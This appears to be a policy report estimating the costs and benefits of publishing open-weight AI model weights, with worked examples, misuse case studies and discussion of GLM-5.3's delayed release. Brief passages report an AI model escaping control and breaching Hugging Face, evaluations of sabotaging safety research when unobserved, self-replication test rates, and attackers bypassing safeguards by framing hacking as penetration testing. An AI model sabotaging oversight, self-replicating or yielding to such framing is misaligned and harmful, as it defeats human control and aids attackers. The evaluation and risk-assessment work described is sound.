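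Vetted access has achieved a good deal. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The institute gets some models before release, and several companies let it read their models' reasoning. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) tested whether models, including a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research when placed in a simulated AI company. The researchers acknowledge that they might miss a model that sabotaged research only when it was confident it would not be caught.

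The main weakness of vetted access is that it depends on the developer's consent. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that AISI can't force a company to disclose information, change a model or delay its release. If a company refuses early access, no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public. An assessor should therefore credit a closed release only with the audits its developer has allowed, and should ask whether the auditors could publish their findings.

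Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes one such limit. AISI could not properly test the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they blocked every serious jailbreak the company had verified. If those safeguards were filters on OpenAI's servers, publishing the weights would not have solved this problem, and auditors would instead have needed more time with the finished service.

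### What existing open models already allow

Research on existing open models can produce general methods for finding and preventing flaws, but it usually can't reveal a flaw that exists only in a new model. The estimate should credit a release only with the progress it adds to developing those general methods.

Suppose research on existing open models has a 30 percent chance of producing a method that would prevent $1 billion of harm if every developer used it, and vetted research on closed models has a 20 percent chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 44 percent (1 − 0.7 × 0.8). If a new open model gives researchers another independent 10 percent chance, the total rises by 5.6 percentage points to 49.6 percent. If half the industry adopts the method and this prevents half the harm, the release reduces expected harm by $28 million.

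The assessor should estimate the chance of success with and without the release and take the difference. Subtracting 30 and 20 from 10 would give a negative number, which makes no sense here. Research projects tend to share ideas and fail for the same reasons, so treating them as independent is a guess.

### Defenders who use open models

Hospitals, software maintainers and security teams can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to their systems, and keep using it even if its developer goes out of business. A closed model that refuses hacking tasks as consistently as Claude Opus 4.7 did in SaferAI's test may also refuse to help legitimate defenders.

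These advantages are plausible, but there is little evidence of how much harm they prevent. Tse and colleagues support their account of defensive use mainly with statements by Nvidia, which sells the chips that run these models, and Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes open weights. They also cite AISI's study of the capability lag, which measured attacks, not defence. None of these sources gives a figure for the losses defenders avoided because they had the weights.

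An assessor can still calculate how effective defence would need to be to offset the added harm from publishing the weights. In the invented example of three groups of attackers, total yearly harm is $17.62 billion if the developer offers the model through an interface and $19.90 billion if it publishes the weights. Both totals include the $16 billion of harm that attackers would cause without the model. Defence can reduce that harm too, so a modest improvement could offset a large increase in attacks.

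If defenders got no benefit from the interface, the two options would lead to equal losses when defensive use of the weights prevented 11.5 percent of all losses (1 − 17.62 ÷ 19.90). If the interface already let defenders prevent 10 percent, they would have to prevent 20.3 percent with the weights. The assessor can ask whether enough organisations would install the model, find flaws in their systems and repair them to reach that level. Delays in defenders' access and use should lower the estimate of prevented losses for the first year.

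Defenders can already download GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a similar new model would help them little more than it would help attackers. An assessor who subtracts what existing models already provide from the attackers' gain has to do the same for the defenders' gain.

Lower prices may help small defenders, but the savings can reduce cybercrime losses only if defenders spend them on better protection. Conffab's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* cites an estimate by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue that wider use of open models could save the global AI economy about $25 billion a year. That is a reason to value openness, but subtracting it from expected cybercrime losses would be a mistake, because the estimate measures money saved on AI rather than losses prevented.

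### Concentration of power

Open weights let companies and governments use a model without depending on the developer's prices, rules or continued service. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore lists the distribution of power among the benefits of open weights, and warns that keeping some models closed might concentrate a large amount of power. In 2024, NTIA expected a more limited benefit. It thought open weights could increase competition among companies that build products on them, but expected little effect on competition among companies that build advanced models, since newcomers would still lack the necessary computing power.

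The research surveys suggest that making weights downloadable doesn't by itself spread access evenly. Dong and colleagues measured how unequally research institutions used different kinds of model in 2026, on a scale from 0 (equal use) to 1 (all use by a single institution). Closed models and small open ones both scored between 0.82 and 0.83. Open models with more than 70 billion parameters, the open models closest to the frontier, scored 0.90. The hardware needed to run them may partly explain the higher score.

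Openness can also shift influence between groups of suppliers. Dunivin found that Chinese models accounted for 60.5 percent of the open-weight choices in papers that used a single family of models in 2026, with Alibaba's Qwen alone making up half. Whether this lowers the risk depends on whose power an assessor worries about. No accepted method converts such shifts into deaths or dollars, so it is better to describe them separately.

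### Loss of control

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework's list of risks that openness increases, because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They say they will add it if such evidence appears. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, publishes some of the strongest open-weight models and so benefits from the omission. But a closed model can also get out of its developer's control, as an unreleased OpenAI model did when it breached Hugging Face's systems in 2026.

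The argument on the other side is that an open-weight model is harder to stop after something goes wrong. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that a downloaded model has no "kill switch", though he opposes a ban and wants the United States to develop safer open models. If a closed model began to act dangerously, its developer could stop running it, unless a copy had escaped. With an open-weight model, everyone running a copy would have to agree to stop, and some might have set it loose deliberately.

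This matters more as models become able to operate on their own. AISI reports that success rates on its tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. AISI had seen no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously. A high score shows that a model might manage to spread if it tried or was told to, but not how likely either is.

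Open weights could also lower the risk, because researchers use them to study deception and the gaming of tests, as in AISI's work on GLM-5. Nobody knows how much that research reduces the chance of a disaster, or how much the inability to recall copies increases it. There is no credible estimate even of whether openness raises or lowers the risk overall. Leaving this effect out of a sum treats it as zero, so an assessor should list it separately and say how large it would have to be, in either direction, to change the decision.

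## Checking the estimate against recorded misuse

After a developer publishes a model's weights, an assessor can compare the forecast with what people do with the model. Records of misuse are less complete for open-weight models than for closed ones, because nobody can monitor private copies the way a company can monitor the users of a closed model it runs.

### Making the forecast checkable

Before the release, the assessor should write down how many recorded incidents the forecast implies. In the invented extortion example, publishing the weights raises the number of successful extortions from 10 a year (200 attempts × 5%) to 18 (300 × 6%). If half the victims report the crime, the police will record about 5 cases a year without the release and 9 with it.

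Chance can easily hide a difference of that size. If the cases are independent, a year with seven reports is about equally likely under either forecast. One year's total is therefore weak evidence even about an 80 percent increase. Over several years, other causes of extortion will change too.

Vague forecasts are harder still to check. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known flaws, which would mean more attacks on systems without security updates. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the NCSC's parent body, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* on 22 September that no comparable rise in attacks had yet appeared. Two months later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in attacks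 since September, mostly through familiar weaknesses. The forecast was right about the direction and the type of attack. But neither the NCSC's forecast nor its announcement quantified the rise, so comparing them can't show whether AI increased attacks by 10 percent or 50.

### Who can see misuse

An attacker who runs GLM-5.2 locally operates "with zero visibility to any provider or defender", according to a security company founder quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Axios also reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

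A hosting company can still see misuse of an open-weight model that it hosts, and someone who uses a closed model through a stolen account may look like the account's owner. An assessor should therefore record both which model the attacker used and how they reached it.

Incident reports also differ in how strong a causal claim they support. Investigators may be able to show that an attacker used a model, that the model helped, or that the harm would not have happened without it. They can establish use from logs, but to show that the model helped, they need to know what it contributed to the attack. The strongest claim depends on what the attacker would have done without the model, and if the question is about openness, the alternatives include using a closed model.

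### Misuse of a closed model

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases, so the number of cases doesn't measure how often people misuse Claude.

In one case, a Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used AI to run phishing campaigns, sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, and rewrite its malware whenever security software detected it. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work when suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 corporate customers of a software company, in about 34 hours.

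Anthropic judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth that AI adds to an attack. It has strong evidence that attackers used Claude and that Claude helped them, because it could see the work being done. But it has to estimate what would have happened without AI. Spies and extortionists stole data long before Claude existed, so some of these thefts would probably have happened anyway, though more slowly.

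These cases show that the harm from models available only through an interface is well above zero. One attacker used a stolen API key, a code that gives software access to a paid account, for about three weeks. The only malicious use Anthropic found of its more capable Fable and Mythos models was one case of illicit distillation. The company points to the safeguards on those models, but restricted access to Mythos and undetected misuse could also explain the finding.

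Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that it polices its service well, although its report also publicises misuse of that service. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* adds that Anthropic can see only the use of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring. Anthropic's cases may therefore underrepresent the most capable attackers.

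### Cheap models and attack frameworks

The NCSC published its finding on 24 November 2026 in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post by three of its officials. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks that used agentic offensive frameworks, software that lets a model plan and carry out a hack with little supervision. According to the post, attackers combined these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

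Resellers can supply closed models, and the NCSC did not divide the rise between the two routes, so an assessor can't attribute all of it to open weights. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency thought the tools gave typical attackers speed, low cost and exhaustive searching, but no new capability. This suggests that, in the harm equation, the tools increase the number of attempts more than the difficulty of the targets attackers can break into.

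An FBI alert from 13 November has more detail about the models. It concerns Artex, a free framework that a Chinese security engineer published in the summer of 2026. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common choice in attacker-controlled installations. They were capable and cheap, and showed no obvious safeguards when attackers described the work as penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission). Campaigns with Artex included thefts of personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, according to the FBI text in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026).

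This is good evidence that attackers prefer an open-weight model, but weaker evidence that they needed the weights, because DeepSeek also sells access to its models through its own interface. Artex also works with Claude and GPT. Greig reports that Amazon found groups stealing access keys and using them to pay for the AI that searched for more keys. Without DeepSeek's models, some attackers would presumably have relied more on stolen access.

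Counts of Artex installations vary widely. Lake's *ARTEX* (2026) reports that the security company Censys detected 1,465 computers with exposed copies in early November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports 8,427 exposed control panels, but that total covers 1 June to 24 November and includes some that belonged to researchers. About 90 percent of the panels first appeared after the developer withdrew the tool on 8 October, so the withdrawal clearly didn't stop its spread. These figures count copies of the framework, so they don't show how many attacks took place or how many copies were connected to an open-weight model.

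### Two campaigns reconstructed from attackers' files

When no provider reports the misuse, investigators may depend on files that attackers leave behind. The Israeli security firm Dream found an archive of nearly 1,400 files from an attack on Taiwan's government, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. The attackers ran up to eight AI agents at once, in 12 waves over about four days in early July 2026. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that they mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

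The files are strong evidence that AI agents carried out much of the attack. Dream concluded that building such a system takes careful adjustment and more work than running a model, so the attackers' own skill also contributed. It is less clear whether open weights mattered. CyberScoop describes the AI models as open-source, but the two products it names, Hermes and OpenClaw, are agent frameworks. A framework's code can be open while the model it calls is closed, so an assessor should not count this as an open-weight incident until somebody identifies the model.

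Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a case in which the model is known. A hacker in China ran DeepSeek through Hermes and sent it orders over Telegram. While carrying out one of them, the agent accidentally put the hacker's whole working directory online, including the logs of its attacks.

The logs show DeepSeek choosing targets, downloading published attack code and trying to break in. Every recovered attempt failed because the targets lacked the settings that the attacks required. The hacker did steal data from three organisations and run commands on 11 other systems, but with conventional methods. Using DeepSeek and conventional methods combined, the hacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets. Recording only "attacker used DeepSeek" and "data stolen" would attribute harm to the model that it apparently did not cause.

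This case also shows how the record can fail to show the value of closed access. The hacker had tried Western models, and OpenAI's safeguards blocked requests that broke its rules. OpenAI then disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign, before Unit 42 had shared its findings. The researchers think such controls probably pushed the hacker towards DeepSeek. However, the hacker used DeepSeek's model through the company's own service rather than a private copy, so DeepSeek could in principle have monitored the misuse.

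Both investigations came from cybersecurity companies, which benefit when customers worry about AI. The companies also found attackers who had left their files accessible, so more careful attackers are probably missing from the record.

An assessment of how much AI helps unskilled attackers can go out of date within months. Soon after GLM-5.2 came out, a consultant at GuidePoint Security told Axios that many of the AI-made attack programs researchers had found were not very good, and that few hackers had the skill to use AI at large scale. By November, CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that delegated decisions to AI agents. Johnson recounts one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker gave only basic instructions and the agent found and exploited a flaw after 90 minutes.

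### Altered models and abuse images

Altered copies of open-weight models are easier to observe than their users, because people post many of the copies on public sites. Besides the thousands of text models tuned to disable safeguards, Casper and colleagues cite research that found variants tuned specifically for malicious tasks. These counts measure supply, but don't show how many people use the copies or for what. Some users want an unrestricted model for fiction or security research.

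The total can also overcount or undercount altered models. If 2,000 altered models include ten compressed versions of each original, only 200 are distinct. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes jailbroken and custom models that criminals sell on underground markets, which public counts omit. To estimate effective access, it is more useful to know how soon after a release the first good altered copy appeared and how many people downloaded it.

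Sexual images are probably the best documented harm of openness. The model may run on a private computer, but the images often circulate, so investigators can find them without seeing anyone's requests. Casper and colleagues state that altered open-weight image models are the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material. They base this partly on a 2024 report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, and on 2025 work by Hawkins and colleagues.

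Evidence about which tools offenders use to make fake sexual images can show that they used open models and that the models helped, since the models produce the images. It comes closer than the hacking evidence to showing that openness was necessary, because offenders can alter an open model and avoid a provider's filters. But not every image is additional harm, since people made fake sexual images before these models spread.

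For a new image model, the assessor also has to decide how much misuse to attribute to older models. The new model adds harm if it makes images more realistic, runs on cheaper hardware or needs fewer pictures of the victim. One offender may produce thousands of images, so an image count can't isolate the added harm. Assessors should also count victims and offenders where they can.

### Correcting for detection

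If investigators detect only some cases, dividing the recorded number by the detection rate gives an estimate of the total:

estimated cases = recorded cases ÷ detection rate

As an invented example, suppose the record contains 30 cases involving closed models and 5 involving open-weight models, a ratio of six to one. If investigators detect 60 percent of closed-model cases but only 5 percent of open-weight cases, the estimated totals are 50 and 100, so open-weight models account for twice as many cases. The next table shows how much this result depends on the detection rate for open-weight cases.

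| Detection rate for open-weight models | Estimated cases | Compared with 50 closed-model cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 250 | Five times as many |
| 5% | 100 | Twice as many |
| 8% | About 63 | A quarter more |
| 10% | 50 | Equal |
| 20% | 25 | Half as many |

Raising the rate for open models from 5 to 10 percent removes the difference. The same five-point increase for closed models, from 60 to 65 percent, would lower their total only from 50 to 46. An assessor should therefore spend most of the effort on estimating the lower rate and report the result for a wide range of its possible values.

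Small counts add another source of error. If cases enter the record independently, a count of 5 is compatible with a long-run average from about 1.6 to 11.7. Even if the assessor knew the detection rate was exactly 5 percent, the true total could plausibly be from 32 to 233. An empty record also offers little reassurance. With 20 real cases and a 5 percent detection rate, there is a 36 percent chance that investigators find none (0.95²⁰).

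Testers can measure the detection rate for a closed model by posing as abusive customers and counting how many of them the developer catches. This works only if the testers behave like real attackers, including those who use stolen accounts. Nobody can run the same test on private copies of an open model, but two investigators can estimate the total number of incidents by comparing their lists. Suppose one finds 20 open-model cases, the other finds 15, and 3 cases are on both lists. The first investigator found 3 of the second's 15 cases, or 20 percent. If the first also found 20 percent of all cases, the total is 100 (20 ÷ 0.2). If both tend to find the same careless attackers, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

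The share of misuse that is detected can also change over time. If investigators begin to find 10 percent of cases instead of 5, the number of recorded cases doubles without any increase in misuse. Publicity about Artex may have raised detection somewhat in the autumn of 2026, since companies knew better what to look for. The frameworks are noisy, which makes them easy to detect, but Martin reports that the NCSC has warned that later ones may be stealthier. If they are, recorded attacks could fall while actual attacks rise.

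### From corrected counts to added harm

A corrected count still includes incidents that would have happened anyway. Suppose that the model made a real contribution in 60 of the 100 estimated open-model cases, and that 20 of those 60 would not have happened if the developer had offered the model only through a public interface. An assessor who forecast the marginal risk of publishing the weights should compare the forecast with those 20 cases, plus any extra damage in the other 40 where the model helped. If the true detection rate is 10 percent, the estimate of 20 cases falls to 10.

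Even fewer cases may be attributable to the new release if the baseline includes a rival's downloadable model. Investigators can look for evidence of this in attackers' files, such as the list of models the hacker in the DeepSeek case tried.

Incident records also leave out the harm that open-weight models prevent, because an attack that never happens leaves nothing to report. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach by OpenAI's models after closed American models declined to help. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, though it has a commercial interest in making that claim. An assessor who corrects the misuse count for missing cases should also try to account for prevented harm, by asking how many of those flaws the software's owners have fixed and how many they would have found with their existing tools.

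## Moving from the estimate to a release decision

Even if an assessor estimates that publishing a model's weights would prevent more harm than it causes, that is not enough to recommend publication, because the developer can't withdraw the weights afterwards. Hugging Face's page for Z.ai's model, *GLM-5.3*, counts about 410,000 downloads in a month and lists 37 compressed versions. A developer that waits can still publish later. A rare disaster can also outweigh all the everyday harm in the total, and the inputs are uncertain enough to change whether the estimate favours publication.

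### The break-even point

In the invented example of three groups of attackers, publishing the weights adds $2.28 billion of harm a year compared with offering a public interface. The same groups cause $16 billion of harm a year without the model. Publication breaks even if the weights help defenders cut that $16 billion by 14.25 percent (2.28 ÷ 16) more than they could through the interface. The earlier break-even figure of 11.5 percent assumed that defence would also reduce the harm the model adds. The table uses the stricter assumption that defence reduces only the $16 billion.

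| Cut in the $16bn | Effect of publishing, per year | Effect if a rival publishes an equal model in five months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.48bn more harm | $0.62bn more harm |
| 10% | $0.68bn more | $0.28bn more |
| 14.25% | None | None |
| 20% | $0.92bn less | $0.38bn less |
| 30% | $2.52bn less | $1.05bn less |

The rival's model would help both attackers and defenders, so the added harm and the added protection both shrink to five-twelfths of the yearly figure, and the net effect keeps the same sign. A developer who argues that someone else will soon publish a similar model has shown that the decision matters less, but hasn't shown that publication is beneficial.

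The timing within those months can still matter. If defenders take two months to install the model, publication causes $0.38 billion of extra harm before it provides any protection. The final balance doesn't change, as long as defenders would also have needed two months to install the rival's model.

The result also depends on what else the developer could do for defenders. Suppose it could give private copies of the weights to vetted hospitals and software maintainers, and this cut the baseline by 10 percent without a leak. Publication would then add only the other 10 percentage points, worth $1.6 billion a year, and would cost $0.68 billion more than it saved. Commey suggests a similar arrangement for operators of critical infrastructure, who could keep a vetted model on their own machines for emergencies in which commercial services refuse to help.

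### Rare disasters

Suppose defenders cut the baseline by 20 percent, so that publication saves $0.38 billion over the five months. Suppose also that attackers could use the model to cause a disaster costing $200 billion, such as a long failure of a national power grid. If publication raises the probability of that disaster during those months by 0.19 percentage points, it adds $0.38 billion in expected losses, which cancels the saving. For a disaster ten times as large, an increase of 0.019 percentage points would cancel it.

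No existing test can measure such a small change in probability. After one laboratory trial, the forecasters studied by Parry and Williams lowered their estimate of the chance of a major outbreak by 0.1 percentage points, so well-informed people could easily disagree by as much as 0.19 percentage points. An assessor should therefore report the break-even probability and ask experts whether they are confident that the true increase is smaller than that. If they are not, the favourable average only weakly supports publication.

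Commey includes such losses as a one-time cost for each release policy, counting only the expected losses that arise because copies persist and nobody can recall them. Ordinary misuse stays in the yearly total, which avoids counting it twice. A closed model can also have a one-time cost, for example if criminals break into the developer's systems or every customer loses the service at once. Commey sets this cost to zero in the basic version but also tries higher values.

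The developer also has to decide how far ahead to look. If no rival ever published an equal model, the saving of $0.92 billion would recur every year. At Commey's illustrative discount rate of 35 percent, these savings are worth $2.6 billion today (0.92 ÷ 0.35), and the probability of the $200 billion disaster would have to rise by 1.3 percentage points to cancel them out. At a 5 percent rate, they are worth $18.4 billion, and the required increase is 9.2 points. These larger margins are less reassuring than they look because the disaster would also have many more years to happen.

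### Which inputs can change the answer

A sensitivity analysis varies the inputs to see which ones could reverse the result. The next table starts from the case in which defenders cut the baseline by 20 percent and publication saves $0.92 billion a year. Each row changes only one input.

| Input and starting value | Range | Yearly effect of publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the baseline by defenders, 20% | 5% to 30% | $1.48bn more harm to $2.52bn less |
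| Uplift for organised groups, 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 | $1.92bn less to $0.58bn more |
| Organised groups' access through the interface, 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.7 | $0.32bn less to $1.82bn less |
| Uplift for opportunists, 0.5 | 0.25 to 1.0 | $1.27bn less to $0.22bn less |
| Uplift for states, 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.3 | $0.96bn less to $0.76bn less |

Only the first two inputs can individually reverse the answer. The effect of defence matters most but has the least evidence behind it. Another month of work on estimating the uplift for states would be wasted here, but a trial that measured how many flaws hospitals repair with the model could settle the decision.

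Changing one input at a time can also make the answer look more robust than it is. If organised groups' access through the interface is 0.2 and the uplift for opportunists is 1.0, publication adds $0.38 billion of harm a year, although neither change alone would have reversed the answer. Assessors should therefore vary the inputs together as well, and keep related inputs consistent, since a model that helps organised groups more than expected will probably help opportunists more too.

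Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of inputs. Open weights with default safeguards ranked first in 43.6 percent of them, early access for selected defenders followed by publication in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. The assumed benefits of openness, which include privacy, competition and local control, affected the ranking at least as much as how quickly attackers find substitutes. Controlled access ranked first in 31.5 percent of the combinations with the smallest benefits and in 6.5 percent of those with the largest. These percentages are not probabilities, but they show that two people using the same equations could recommend different policies only because they valued competition differently.

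### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework for release decisions about the most capable open-weight models. In it, Tse and colleagues judge risk on four dimensions that each correspond roughly to inputs in the harm equation.

| Dimension | What it covers | Closest inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model and who oversees them | Effective access, chance of detection |
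| Threat source | Attackers, flaws in the model and operating errors | Number of attackers and attempts |
| Enabling capability | What the model makes possible without safeguards | Uplift |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand harm and recover | Success rate, damage, effect of defence |

A release crosses a threshold when the first three factors together exceed what society can absorb. Publishing weights lets more people use the model in more settings with less oversight. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

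The risk estimate places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if people remove the safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, so the developer should release the model in stages, vet who gets access or provide access through an interface. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, only others, such as hosting sites and defenders, can still take measures against the risk.

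The framework gives no numbers for any of this, including how much lower the capability threshold should be, and the example suggests that no single reduction would be right. Suppose a developer accepts the $1.62 billion of yearly harm that the model adds through an interface. To add no more than that with published weights, the model would have to give every group 58 percent less uplift (1 − 1.62 ÷ 3.90). The reduction is 76 percent for the model that mainly helps beginners and 31 percent for the one that mainly helps states.

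Tse and colleagues also leave open how to combine the dimensions, preferring an overall judgement to a separate test for each. They tell developers to weigh added risk against added benefit but give no method, and they accept that different organisations will reach different conclusions about the same model. This flexibility is reasonable where the evidence is poor, but it also lets a developer who wants to publish put a model in the green zone without contradicting the framework.

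A threshold that depends on resilience also needs a rule for whose resilience counts, which the framework lacks. Published weights reach every country at once, including those with weak hospitals and unpatched systems, so a developer in a well-defended country could judge the risk acceptable there while exposing people elsewhere.

Anterola and colleagues, who express thresholds in dollars, write that their calculation does not determine release decisions. An estimate can show that a threshold is inconsistent or that one model is riskier than another, but somebody still has to decide how much expected harm is acceptable and who may impose it on others.

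### What a delay can buy

A staged release can be worth its cost even when immediate publication is better on average. Suppose a rival will publish an equal model in five months, and the developer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that defenders would use the weights to cut the baseline by 20 percent and a 30 percent chance that they would cut it by only 5 percent. Publishing today saves $383 million in the first case and adds $617 million of harm in the second, so the expected saving is $83 million.

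If the developer could learn which case is true by waiting a month, it would publish only in the first case and keep four of the five months of benefit. The expected saving would then be $215 million (0.7 × 383 × 4/5), more than two and a half times the saving from publishing at once. Waiting is worthwhile for up to about three and a half months. With a four-month wait, the expected saving falls to $54 million, less than from publishing at once.

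Delaying the release is worthwhile only because the developer can still cancel it. If the developer would release the weights regardless of what it learned, a month's delay would reduce the expected saving from $83 million to $67 million. A developer who announces a staged release should therefore say in advance which results would make it cancel. During the delay, it can watch for misuse through its interface, have outsiders attempt malicious fine-tuning, and measure how quickly security teams repair the flaws the model finds.

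Time for defenders is a separate benefit, and it can justify a delay that teaches the developer nothing. Commey's condition for a useful head start is that selected defenders put their protection in place before skilled attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public. The probability of this is:

chance of a head start = *μ* ÷ (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

Here *μ* is the yearly rate at which defenders finish deployment, *λ* is the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *τ* is the length of the delay in years. The first part of the formula is the chance that defenders finish before attackers find a substitute, given unlimited time. The second part reduces that chance because the delay is limited. The next table applies the formula to several cases. The first row uses Commey's illustrative rates, and the last uses his example of a nearly useless delay.

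| Average deployment time | Attackers' average wait | Two-week delay | Three months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 9% | 42% | 70% |
| 4.8 months | 6 months | 9% | 38% | 55% |
| 2 weeks | 6 months | 61% | 93% | 93% |
| 24 months | 3 months | 2% | 8% | 11% |

As the first two rows show, the success of a two-week delay depends on whether defenders can act in that time, and hardly at all on the attackers' speed. A longer delay helps slower defenders, but only until attackers find another model. In the last row, even an unlimited delay would succeed only 11 percent of the time.

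The formula describes one typical deployment. It leaves out how many organisations the selected defenders protect, and it assumes that no defender leaks the AI model. Commey therefore recommends tying publication to milestones, such as tested patches and the number of systems protected, rather than to a date. With the basic inputs, the best delay in Commey's model is 1.72 years, but this is close to the two-year maximum he allowed, and he warns against treating it as a recommendation.

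Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview shows that a developer may not control how long defenders' head start lasts. Fasano and colleagues report that selected defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They also argue that the head start ended about five months later, when GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everybody. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its restrictions as useful. Vulnerabilities also still need to be repaired after they are found, so to estimate the harm avoided, an assessor would need to know how many repairs reached users before GLM-5.3 came out.

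### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

The delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights has varied widely. Commey's records show that OpenAI released the weights of the largest GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing it in 2019. The weights of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss came out on the day each model was announced, and Kimi K3's came out 11 days after its announcement.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because of the model's hacking ability. Axios reported that the company was testing and strengthening its controls and had given selected security partners access in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), thought this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified a delayed open release on safety grounds. The weights appeared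 two weeks after the announcement, on 28 August, according to the German site KIberblick's *GLM-5.3*.

Z.ai disclosed a good deal about what the model could do, including its hacking scores and the test settings. It also named the kinds of protection it had added: systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights.

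The download page has no findings from the two weeks of extra evaluation. Z.ai doesn't state there which dangers it tested, whether it tried malicious fine-tuning, what it changed as a result, or what would have led it to keep the weights private. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, present the delay as an example of staged release, but they don't report what the evaluation found or say which of their zones the model belonged in. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Z.ai learned anything from the delay or only postponed the release.

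The delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights probably gave defenders little exclusive time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists subscriptions to the model from $18 a month while the weights were still unavailable. Paying customers could therefore use the model, though Z.ai could screen their requests and close their accounts. And if defenders took 4.8 months on average to deploy their protection, as in Commey's illustration, even a fully exclusive two-week window would have been long enough only 9 percent of the time.

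Independent results came after the weights were released. The American testers at CAISI published their assessment 20 days later, on 17 September. AsiaOne reported Irregular's tests on 29 October, and Japan's AI Safety Institute published its evaluation the next day, according to 日本時事新聞. In the summer, CAISI had also finished assessing GLM-5.2 only after its release, 22 days later. If governments want their findings to influence a release decision, they need access to the model before it is announced, or a delay of more than two weeks before the weights are released.

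Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated attacks but failed against Claude models with safeguards. These results come from a competitor of Z.ai, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests on it. Any changes Z.ai made during the delay did not make the model's refusals hard to bypass.

The licence adds little protection. *GLM-5.3*, published by the Chinese site iFeng, reports that users may modify the model and use it commercially. Only organisations with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue need a security review, and only if they want to offer the model to others as a service. Such a review could make a large cloud company's service safer.

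The delay was still better than immediate release because it gave some partners early access and set a precedent that customers and governments can hold other developers to. Publishing an account of the findings would have made the delay much more useful, with little burden on Z.ai.

### How current rules treat open weights

The EU AI Act exempts models with free and open licences from some documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. According to Tse and colleagues, developers of open models that pose a systemic risk must still evaluate them, carry out adversarial testing, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. A licence with a special condition for large companies, like GLM-5.3's, may not count as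 free and open.

Somebody who modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a provider if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines suggest a rough threshold of one third of the computing power used for the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person who publishes a copy without safeguards would usually fall below the threshold.

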